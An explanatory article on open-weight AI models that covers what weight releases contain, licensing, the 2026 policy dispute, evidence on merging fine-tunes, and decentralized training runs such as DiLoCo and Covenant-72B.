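# Open-weight AI models: pooled contribution, competition and what inspection of trained weights reveals

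## What is released when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a neural network learns in training. The weights and architecture together determine what the network computes. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have released open-weight models.

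Supporters of publishing weights often cite the record of open-source software. They argue that many contributors can improve a shared model, which strengthens competition, and that many inspectors can make it safer. Critics reply that, unlike source code, trained weights cannot be read line by line, and that separate improvements to them do not simply add up. Much of the disagreement depends on what the download contains.

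### How training sets the weights

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. A language model takes in text encoded as numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text.

The weights start out random. The training program then runs passages of real text through the network and measures how badly the network predicted each next piece. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower this error, called the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

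A very small model might have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by it. Suppose w starts at 1 and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The model predicts 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. After more rounds, w settles at 3. Training set this value, not a programmer, and a reader can't tell from it whether the training used one example or a million. A reader can see from the single weight that the model triples its input, but it is hopeless to read billions of weights this way.

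### What the download contains

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot offered the model only through its own platform. Eleven days later, it posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

Nearly all of that is weight files. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot stores mainly in a four-bit format. At four bits each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes; scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision probably make up the difference. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but loses some accuracy. At sixteen bits per weight, a common format in training, the model would need 5.6 terabytes.

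A configuration file describes the shape of the network, which is needed to interpret the weights. The model card, a page that accompanies the files, lists the main values. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the network has 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. It selects 16 experts for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so it uses only about 104 billion parameters at a time. The release also includes a small tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and assigns each one a number from a vocabulary of about 160,000 entries.

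With these pieces and enough hardware, a user can load the model with a few lines of Python. Moonshot AI's instructions include a setting that lets the loading software run code from the model's own repository. So a release of this kind can include ordinary source code, which people can read and correct, but that code is for running the finished network.

The download leaves out most of the information about how the model was made. Kimi K3's model card covers architecture, benchmark scores, number format, deployment and licence, but has no section on training data. Developers of open-weight models usually also withhold the code that filtered the data and ran the training, as well as the failed runs from which they learned which settings to avoid.

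### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, while Anthropic's Claude is closed, so customers use Claude through an app or an online service and never receive the model's files. The newest versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

Open-source AI is a stricter category. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI which rests on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must release three things:

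- the parameters;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement does not require releasing the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this on the ground that the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records. Some people in the field wanted full disclosure, but the organisation replied that this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute Ai2 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible terms.

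Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, is a more recent example of this fuller kind of release. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by one of the model's makers, lists the full training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights partway through training. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts the dataset at six trillion tokens. Ai2 wants outsiders to be able to reproduce experiments, and its *Open by design* (2026) argues that this requires data and methods as well as weights. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total, so the model that outsiders can study most completely is much smaller than the largest one they can download.

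### What the licences permit

Weights that anyone can download may still come with conditions. The most permissive common terms are the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. The MIT licence grants the right to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift among Chinese developers towards such terms. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released its R1 model under the MIT licence the next month.

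Moonshot AI has instead made its license more restrictive. Its earlier K2 model used the MIT wording with one added condition, that very large commercial products display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces this license as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. The K3 license keeps a similar condition for products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, and adds a heavier one. A company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The condition also conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently describing K3 as "open weight" and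 never as open source.

### What people do with weights, and what they can do without them

People most often change a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes written in its own style. The released model is then called the base model, and the hospital's version is called a derivative. Models made by merging or compressing existing weights are also derivatives.

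Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require access to the second model's weights, so developers can distil closed models too. Whether Chinese companies have done so improperly is a separate dispute.

Few people own machines that can run a model of K3's size. Most use a host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples, and contends that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. On the day of K3's release, Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so competition had not yet lowered the price.

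Researchers distinguish between black-box and white-box access to a model. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, a person can also read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input. Downloading the weights gives a person white-box access, but customers of a hosting service usually have only black-box access, even if the weights are free to download elsewhere.

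### The dispute

Kimi K3 intensified a long-running argument about open-weight models. Its scores approached those of the leading American systems, and reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's response.

The response was an open letter of 24 July 2026. The first edition, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google soon did, and both appear with Amazon in the longer list under Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*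 (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic did not sign. Both sides have a commercial interest, since many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or hosting, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without training one from scratch. They say this increases competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers who hold the model themselves cannot be locked in by a single supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety because a broad community can examine the models' behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. They also say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as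 the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control a model after releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The signatories write about examining the *behaviour* of models, which people can do by running them. They never claim that anyone can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

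Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had pointed to that gap a year earlier, in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for the Big Technology Podcast (transcript at The Singju Post). Kantrowitz asked whether customers might swap Anthropic's models for open ones once those were good enough. Amodei replied that open source does not work in AI as it has in other fields, primarily because people can see the source code of ordinary software and "here we can't see inside the model". He said the benefits of many people adding to the same work do not "quite work in the same way". He called the whole question a red herring. He cared whether a rival model was good, and he said that a large open model still is not free, since someone has to run it and make it fast.

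Fortune (2025) paraphrased Amodei as saying that open-source development of AI is impossible as AI now stands. The transcript is milder, since he did not claim that outsiders can do nothing with weights. He said that cloud providers increasingly offer the same options, such as fine-tuning, for closed models, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers investigate activations. That would give customers some white-box access without downloading the weights.

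Amodei concluded that openness is the wrong thing to look at. The Open Source Initiative starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that developers should release more than the weights. Its FAQ contrasts the Linux kernel, which humans wrote and developers can read and rebuild, with language models, whose behaviour is often inexplicable and whose training even their makers struggle to repeat.

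By July 2026 Amodei had conceded more. In a statement that Anthropic published three days after the letter, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The point about competition is slightly at odds with his earlier "red herring" remark, though that remark was about which rivals worried Anthropic and this one was about the market as a whole. Later, in an exchange on X, he added that open weights help somewhat against the concentration of power but shift power towards whoever has the most compute.

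He rejected two of the safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to roll out. He also noted that guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to open-weight models, and that nobody can recall them. He proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and using the results to judge whether open ones carry extra risk. However, the word "necessarily" is his. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

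Not everyone believes Amodei's denial. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in November 2026 that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that open models would become illegal and he would stay in control, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei's motives don't determine whether trained weights behave like source code, and both sides have so far argued that question mostly by analogy. The signatories base their case for pooled improvement on the history of software and cite no measurements on models, and Amodei gave Kantrowitz no example of contributions that failed to build on each other.

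## Can many outsiders improve the same trained model?

Researchers can test the software analogy directly by combining the weights of several fine-tunes of one base model and measuring whether the result performs better than each fine-tune alone. It sometimes does, but the gains are small when the fine-tunes come from people who don't know each other. Most people who publish derivatives never try combining weights.

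### A patch to code and a change to weights

In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel compared building models with developing open-source software, step by step. A contributor to open-source software submits a patch, a single change to the code, to the maintainers, the small group who look after the main copy. They read the patch, run automated tests and accept or reject it. If two contributors have changed the same line in incompatible ways, version-control software flags a merge conflict, which someone resolves by hand. Everyone who updates the software then gets the improvement. Raffel pointed out that Python would lack Boolean variables, sets and thousands of bug fixes if it had never changed after its first release.

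Released models mostly stay unchanged. "They are never updated!" Raffel wrote in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a later version of the essay published in *Communications of the ACM*. People use a model as released until a better one replaces it. Raffel wanted a large community to keep improving shared models instead, and he described what would have to change.

One obstacle is that each step of ordinary training adjusts every weight, so a contributor has to share the whole model to share a change. Raffel thought this was solvable. He and his co-workers had already trained models by changing as few as 0.5% of the weights, with results similar to changing all of them.

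Reviewers can't read even a small patch to a model the way they read a patch to software. In a login program's code, they can see that a line now rejects empty passwords, but a model patch is a list of numbers, so the maintainers have to rely entirely on tests. Testing takes a lot of computation, because developers of a general model care about dozens of tasks and may have to fine-tune the model on each one to see whether the patch helped. The standard for passing is also vaguer than in software. Raffel cited Christian Kästner's observation that no specification defines a correct model, so the challenge is to judge whether a model is acceptable.

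Conflicts between contributions are also harder to spot in weights than in code. Two incompatible edits to the same line of code stop the merge, but averaging two weight files of the same shape always produces a valid file. Contributors have to run the merged model to find out whether it is any good.

Raffel invented a model called CLAMP to show what he was hoping for. A university with little computing power trains the first version. A second university and a foundation each train it further in parallel, altering only a few weights. The maintainers test both updates, merge them and release version 1.0.1. Raffel's research group then built some of the tools for this. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git, the most widely used version-control program, to handle models. CLAMP also depends on combining two separately trained updates into something better than either,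 which is harder than keeping a history of changes.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

The closest thing to a patch in common use is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model stores its weights in a table, or matrix, W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

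W' = W + BA

B is a matrix with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A is a matrix with r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank, r, is small, often 8 or 16. Multiplying B by A gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the correction can change every weight in W. But with r = 8, the contributor trains only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in W.

The corrections can't vary freely, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. This is often good enough for teaching a model a style or a narrow task, which may need only a few kinds of change. B usually starts at zero, so W' equals W when training begins and gradually moves away from it.

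The contributor can publish B and A alone, as a small file called an adapter. A user can add an adapter to the base model, remove it, or keep several and switch between them. In those respects an adapter is much like a patch. But it works only with the base model it was made for, and it can affect the model's response to any input, whereas a patch to a login program has little effect on the rest of the system.

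A user can also apply two adapters to the same base, either by adding both corrections in full, which gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, or by adding half of each. The arithmetic is simple, but the combined model isn't guaranteed to work well.

### Averaging and task vectors

Merging means combining the weights of several models without further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe it as needing less computation than retraining or running several models side by side. The simplest method averages each weight across the models.

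Averaging the weights of two models that work perfectly can produce one that doesn't work at all, even when each model has only two weights. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x, and the target is f(x) = x. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the problem perfectly, including (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average of these two pairs is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

A base model with weights (0.9, 0.9) outputs 0.81x, which is a bit low. One contributor fine-tunes it to (1.1, 0.9), and another fine-tunes it to (0.9, 1.1). Both of these models output 0.99x. Averaging their weights gives (1, 1), which outputs exactly the target, x, and so is better than either of them.

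The models' starting points explain the difference. The two fine-tunes share an ancestor and have stayed close to it, so their average is also a sensible model. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) represent models trained from separate random starts, which learned the same function with different weights. In a real network, the units can differ in order as well as sign. One model may compute a feature in its seventh unit and another in its four-hundredth, so averaging mixes unrelated features. Researchers can sometimes fix this by matching up the units before averaging, which is called neuron alignment. In the toy network, that means flipping both signs of the second model, which turns it into (1, 1) without changing its output.

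A shared ancestor is no guarantee either. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tune's weights gives what researchers call a task vector, the change that the fine-tuning made:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the base and θᵢ for those of fine-tune i. The task vectors in the toy case are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Task arithmetic merges models by adding their task vectors to the base, scaled by a number λ:

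θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With two models and λ = ½, this is the same as averaging. With λ = 1, both changes apply in full, and the toy network becomes (1.1, 1.1), which outputs 1.21x. That is further from the target than the base model's output was. Each contributor's change was big enough to close nearly the whole gap alone, so together they overshoot the target.

Fine-tunes can also drift too far apart for averaging to work. Suppose longer training had taken them to (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Both output exactly x, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), outputs about 1.56x.

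The same arithmetic applies to LoRA adapters, which store a change to the model's weights as the product of two matrices, BA. Since BA = (−B)(−A), two adapters can make the same change with matrices of opposite sign, and averaging the B's and the A's separately may cancel them out. It is safer to multiply each pair first and then average the products.

### Merging real language models

An example with two weights can't show how often a possible outcome occurs in models with billions of weights. The most favourable evidence comes from experiments on Google's PaLM-2 in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). Yadav, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned versions with 1 to 64 billion parameters on eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, then merged two, four, six or eight of these specialists at a time, in 384 experiments. Larger models merged better, and so did models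 that had learned to follow instructions before they specialised. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, merges of eight large ones often did better than a single model trained on all eight tasks together.

That is real pooling, but one team made all the parts from the same base, each for a separate job. Adding more parts also brings smaller and smaller gains. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers specialists in nine fields. Merging five of the nine gave about 85% of the total improvement, and merging six gave about 90%. The paper also finds that larger models are easier to merge.

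Strangers on the internet don't divide the work up so neatly. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested what happens with fine-tunes that people had published for their own purposes. They took twelve for each of four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks. These are the averages over the four base models for task arithmetic, the method that did best:

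| Fine-tunes merged | Share of results that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Three out of four individual fine-tunes scored worse than the model they started from, possibly because their makers wanted a better medical assistant or storyteller and cared little about general benchmarks. But merging eight or more fine-tunes beat the base model every time, and for three of the four base models it usually beat the best single fine-tune too. So even a random set of fine-tunes contains some knowledge that can be usefully combined.

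The improvement was only about one point, on base models that averaged 55.3%. Hitit and colleagues added every task vector at full strength, the setting that overshoots in the toy network. They probably avoided overshooting because the merged models stayed close to the base.

More elaborate methods did worse. TIES discards the smallest changes, uses the rest to decide whether each weight should go up or down, and ignores changes in the opposite direction. With all twelve fine-tunes, it gained 0.13 points. Iso-C, which evens out the strength of the different directions in the combined change, lost 5.36. These methods were developed in experiments with cleanly separated tasks, and Hitit and colleagues suspect that the methods' assumptions fail for a random collection of fine-tunes.

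General benchmarks don't measure whether each contributor's speciality survives merging, which is what most contributors care about. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They drew 25 groups of eight LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B at random from a public collection, merged each group and tested the merged model on every member's task. In about two-thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% below the specialist on at least one task. It stayed within 10% of the specialists on every task in only one group.

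In another test, Cao and colleagues averaged eight specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because averaging eight models shrinks each fine-tune's change to an eighth of its size, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.0% to 63.2%. On a yes-or-no test about what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far worse than guessing.

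They tried five merging methods, and the choice of tasks explained the losses much better than the choice of method did. Differences in the models' activations predicted well which merges would fail, while conflicts between the weights themselves, such as one fine-tune raising a number that another lowers, hardly predicted it. If two specialists represent the same sentence in very different ways inside the network, no model in between can match both. Cao and colleagues derive a limit of Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)) on the squared error, where Δ is the greatest distance between the specialists' representations and d is the number of dimensions. The limit approaches Δ²/2 when d is large. It is best treated as a worst case for many specialists, because the midpoint between just two is never more than Δ/2 from either, a squared error of Δ²/4. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to merge contributions,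 because comparing the weight files, as a maintainer would compare two code patches, gives little warning that a merge will fail.

How long each contributor trains also matters. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports on averaging specialist models that had trained for between a quarter of a reference period and five times that period. For models with 4 billion parameters, the merged model's mathematics score fell from 64.8% to 20.3% as training grew longer. The base model scored 61.6% without fine-tuning, so merging gained about three points after short training and lost about forty after long training. This matches the drift in the toy case. With larger models, methods that discard part of each task vector still worked after longer training, so the choice of method also matters.

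This creates a coordination problem that software doesn't have in the same form. A contributor who wants a good medical model trains it until it is good at medicine, which may be well past the point where its weights average well with anyone else's. To pool their work, contributors would have to agree in advance on a base model, a division of tasks and a stopping point. Raffel also suggested designs in which each contributor trains a separate block of the network, so their changes can't conflict.

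### What outsiders make

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository to which several people can commit changes, according to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023). So people can already work on a shared copy, but they mostly make their own.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses uploaders' labels of what they started from to arrange 1.86 million models on the site into family trees, each with a base model at its root. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised versions, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. In the wider data, too, quantised versions and adapters seldom lead to further models. Merges, the only derivatives that recombine separate work, are much rarer than the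 other types.

Quantised versions don't make a model cleverer, but they are among the most useful things outsiders provide, since they let people run models that would otherwise not fit on their machines. Fine-tuners favour small models for the same reason. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counts more than 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and over 1,100 of Google's Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, has more than 500. (Nvidia, which publishes many open models, supports AI World's research programme.)

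Knowledge about how to make these models is lost as people modify them. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Unlike a code patch, which shows exactly what its author changed, a fine-tune with a thin model card doesn't reveal the training data or settings, so the next person has little to learn from except the trained weights. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child also had a different licence, most often a looser one, which the parent's terms may not allow.

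Unlike trained weights, the programs that load, run, test and merge models are ordinary source code, so contributors can read and patch them in the usual way. A fix that makes such a program faster helps everyone who uses it, whichever model they run. Hitit and colleagues, for example, put all the merging methods they compared into mergekit, a shared library, so that one program could run them all. The open-source analogy fits this software well, though a closed developer can use the same programs.

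Training recipes come mostly from the original developers, and only some of them share theirs. Besides Ai2's Olmo, AI World singles out Nvidia's Nemotron, and counts 145 accepted conference papers in 2026 that built on it. AI World argues that weights alone rarely lead to that much research, but the count doesn't prove this because AI World gives no comparable figure for a popular model without a recipe.

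### Do the derivatives beat the originals?

The supplement to *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, a paper on trade policy by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), compares 189 official releases from developers such as Meta and Alibaba with 1,792 fine-tunes and other derivatives by the community. All 1,981 models are of American or Chinese origin and come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers downloaded the data in June 2026, but the models date from April 2023 to March 2025.

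The paper sorts the models into three size classes: under 10 billion parameters, 10 to 30 billion, and 30 billion or more. It tracks the best score that any model in each class had reached by each month on six benchmarks, which cover following instructions, hard reasoning, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning over long texts and broad professional knowledge. The best derivatives matched or beat the best official releases, and their advantage was greatest among the small models. The paper shows the gains in charts but gives no figures for them in the text.

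This is the best evidence that outsiders can improve on a developer's own release, but it has a serious weakness, because it compares the best of a large group with the best of a small one. If fine-tuning only shuffled scores at random, a community model would still rank first about 90% of the time, since 1,792 of the 1,981 entries are community models. The same effect could explain part of the difference between size classes, if small models attract more attempts because they cost less to fine-tune. A fairer test is whether a typical derivative scores higher than its base model. In the much smaller sample of Hitit and colleagues, the typical derivative scored lower.

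People who publish fine-tunes can choose or train them with the leaderboard's public benchmarks in mind, which raises scores without making the models more useful. The leaderboard also stops sixteen months before Kimi K3, so it can't show whether original developers have since learned to get more out of their own models, leaving less for others to add, or whether the larger community has become better at improving them.

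Even where a better derivative exists, people may not find it. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) reports tests of more than 2,000 models. It compares only fine-tunes of the same ancestor, which all need the same computing power to run. Every family tree contained little-used models that outperformed the popular choices, including on general ability. Here too, the best result among many may be partly luck. Still, downloads probably don't track quality closely, because most users can check very little. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Good documentation may be a sign of a good model, or it may just attract users.

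In a software project, the maintainers do this sorting for everyone by rejecting weak patches and merging good ones into the version that people install anyway. On Hugging Face, a user has to search among more than two million models.

### What goes back to the developer

Nobody seems to have counted how often a developer takes an outsider's weights back into its own model. Laufer and colleagues drew their family trees from parent to child, so the trees wouldn't show whether a developer had learned something from a derivative. Many derivatives also aren't public. The MIT and Apache licences let a hospital, for example, keep its fine-tune private, as they would with modified software.

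Outsiders probably contribute little back as weights. Developers tend to replace a model with a new one, as Moonshot AI did when it followed K2 with K3, and task vectors from the old model may be useless on the new one. In the toy network, adding (0.2, 0) to the base (0.9, 0.9) improved its output from 0.81x to 0.99x. If the developer's next model had the weights (−0.9, −0.9), it would behave exactly like the old one, but adding the same task vector would give (−0.7, −0.9) and worsen the output from 0.81x to 0.63x. The vector may still work if the new model is a continuation of the old one, but if the developer starts afresh, each contributor has to do the fine-tuning again.

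The knowledge behind a derivative can survive the change. The developer can use a published dataset, training method or bug report in the next model, and the same material helps people fine-tune that model again. These contributions are readable, like source code, but they are missing when a derivative is documented only by automatically generated text.

Developers also use merging. Yadav and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both did, and that a common use is to combine versions of one model from different stages of training or with different data. A developer that works this way controls the ancestor, the tasks and the length of training, which strangers find hard to coordinate. Closed developers can do the same with their own teams, and PaLM-2 was itself a closed model. So merging alone gives open-weight models no advantage, and any advantage has to come from outsiders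 who bring data or skills that the company lacks.

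## Can scattered contributors train a large model together?

Fine-tunes, merges and quantised versions all start from a base model, usually one that a company paid to train and then gave away. If companies stopped doing that, outsiders would have to pool enough computing power to train their own. Several groups have now trained models from scratch over the internet. The strongest, from March 2026, performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023, and training it probably took about a twentieth of the computing power used to train Kimi K3.

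### Why training usually happens in one place

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. Each group then calculates a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change. The groups average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

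A gradient has one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026) that chips inside one machine can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and machines in the same data centre can exchange tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

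Unreliable machines are the other obstacle. All the machines must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip stops the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer's machine may disconnect permanently.

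### Low-communication training

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found that the copies don't need to stay identical. A round of DiLoCo training has four steps:

1. Every participant starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the data for a few hundred steps without contacting anyone.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights, θᵢ, from the shared weights. The participants average these differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ), where k is the number of participants.
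4. An outer update applies the average to the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

The simplest outer update is θ_new = θ − αΔ. If α is 1, the new shared weights are the average of everyone's weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so the shared weights move further in directions that recur.

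A single round of DiLoCo with plain averaging is the same as merging fine-tunes of one base model. Merges of strangers' models often fail because the models have trained too long on different tasks. DiLoCo trains all the copies on the same task and synchronizes them before they drift too far apart.

How often contributors exchange data decides whether a run is feasible. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it over a 1 gigabit-per-second link takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and each needs ten seconds of computing, for a total of about 12 days. Transfers would add three and a half years if contributors exchanged data after every step, but only 2.6 days if they did so every 500 steps. Common averaging methods move roughly twice as much data per exchange, so both delays would roughly double,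 but the second would still be 500 times shorter.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on small models, with at most 400 million parameters. They mainly measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Eight participants exchanging updates every 500 steps trained a model with 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02. Conventional training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. Running eight times as many conventional steps in sequence reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

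Adding participants helps less and less. Going from eight to 64 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), finding that splitting a run among eight participants instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the same penalty applied at every further eightfold increase, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing of a central one, but nobody has tested this.

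### What the public runs produced

Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo in 2024. Nous Research then used a related method to train Consilience on its Psyche network. Both companies accepted only approved participants, but anyone with the right hardware could help train Covenant-72B, a model from March 2026.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on all three and on two models trained in single clusters, Llama 2 and K2. This K2 is from the research group LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot AI's K2. The computing figures below are estimates, using the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

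| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Where it trained | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
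| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience, which was still in training, did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B matched both centrally trained models on MMLU but scored 0.5 to 5.4 points below them on four tests of common sense and basic knowledge. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9% of a set of school math problems, compared with 79.0% for K2 and 52.2% for Llama 2.

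So training over the internet didn't ruin the model. But Llama 2 is a weak standard for 2026, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark hinted in *ImportAI 449* by pointing out that it came out in 2023. Covenant AI also had access to better-filtered web text than Meta had then, which may explain how it got a similar score from about half as many tokens. Epoch AI rated INTELLECT-1 about level with a model of the same date, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters but took a similar amount of computing to train.

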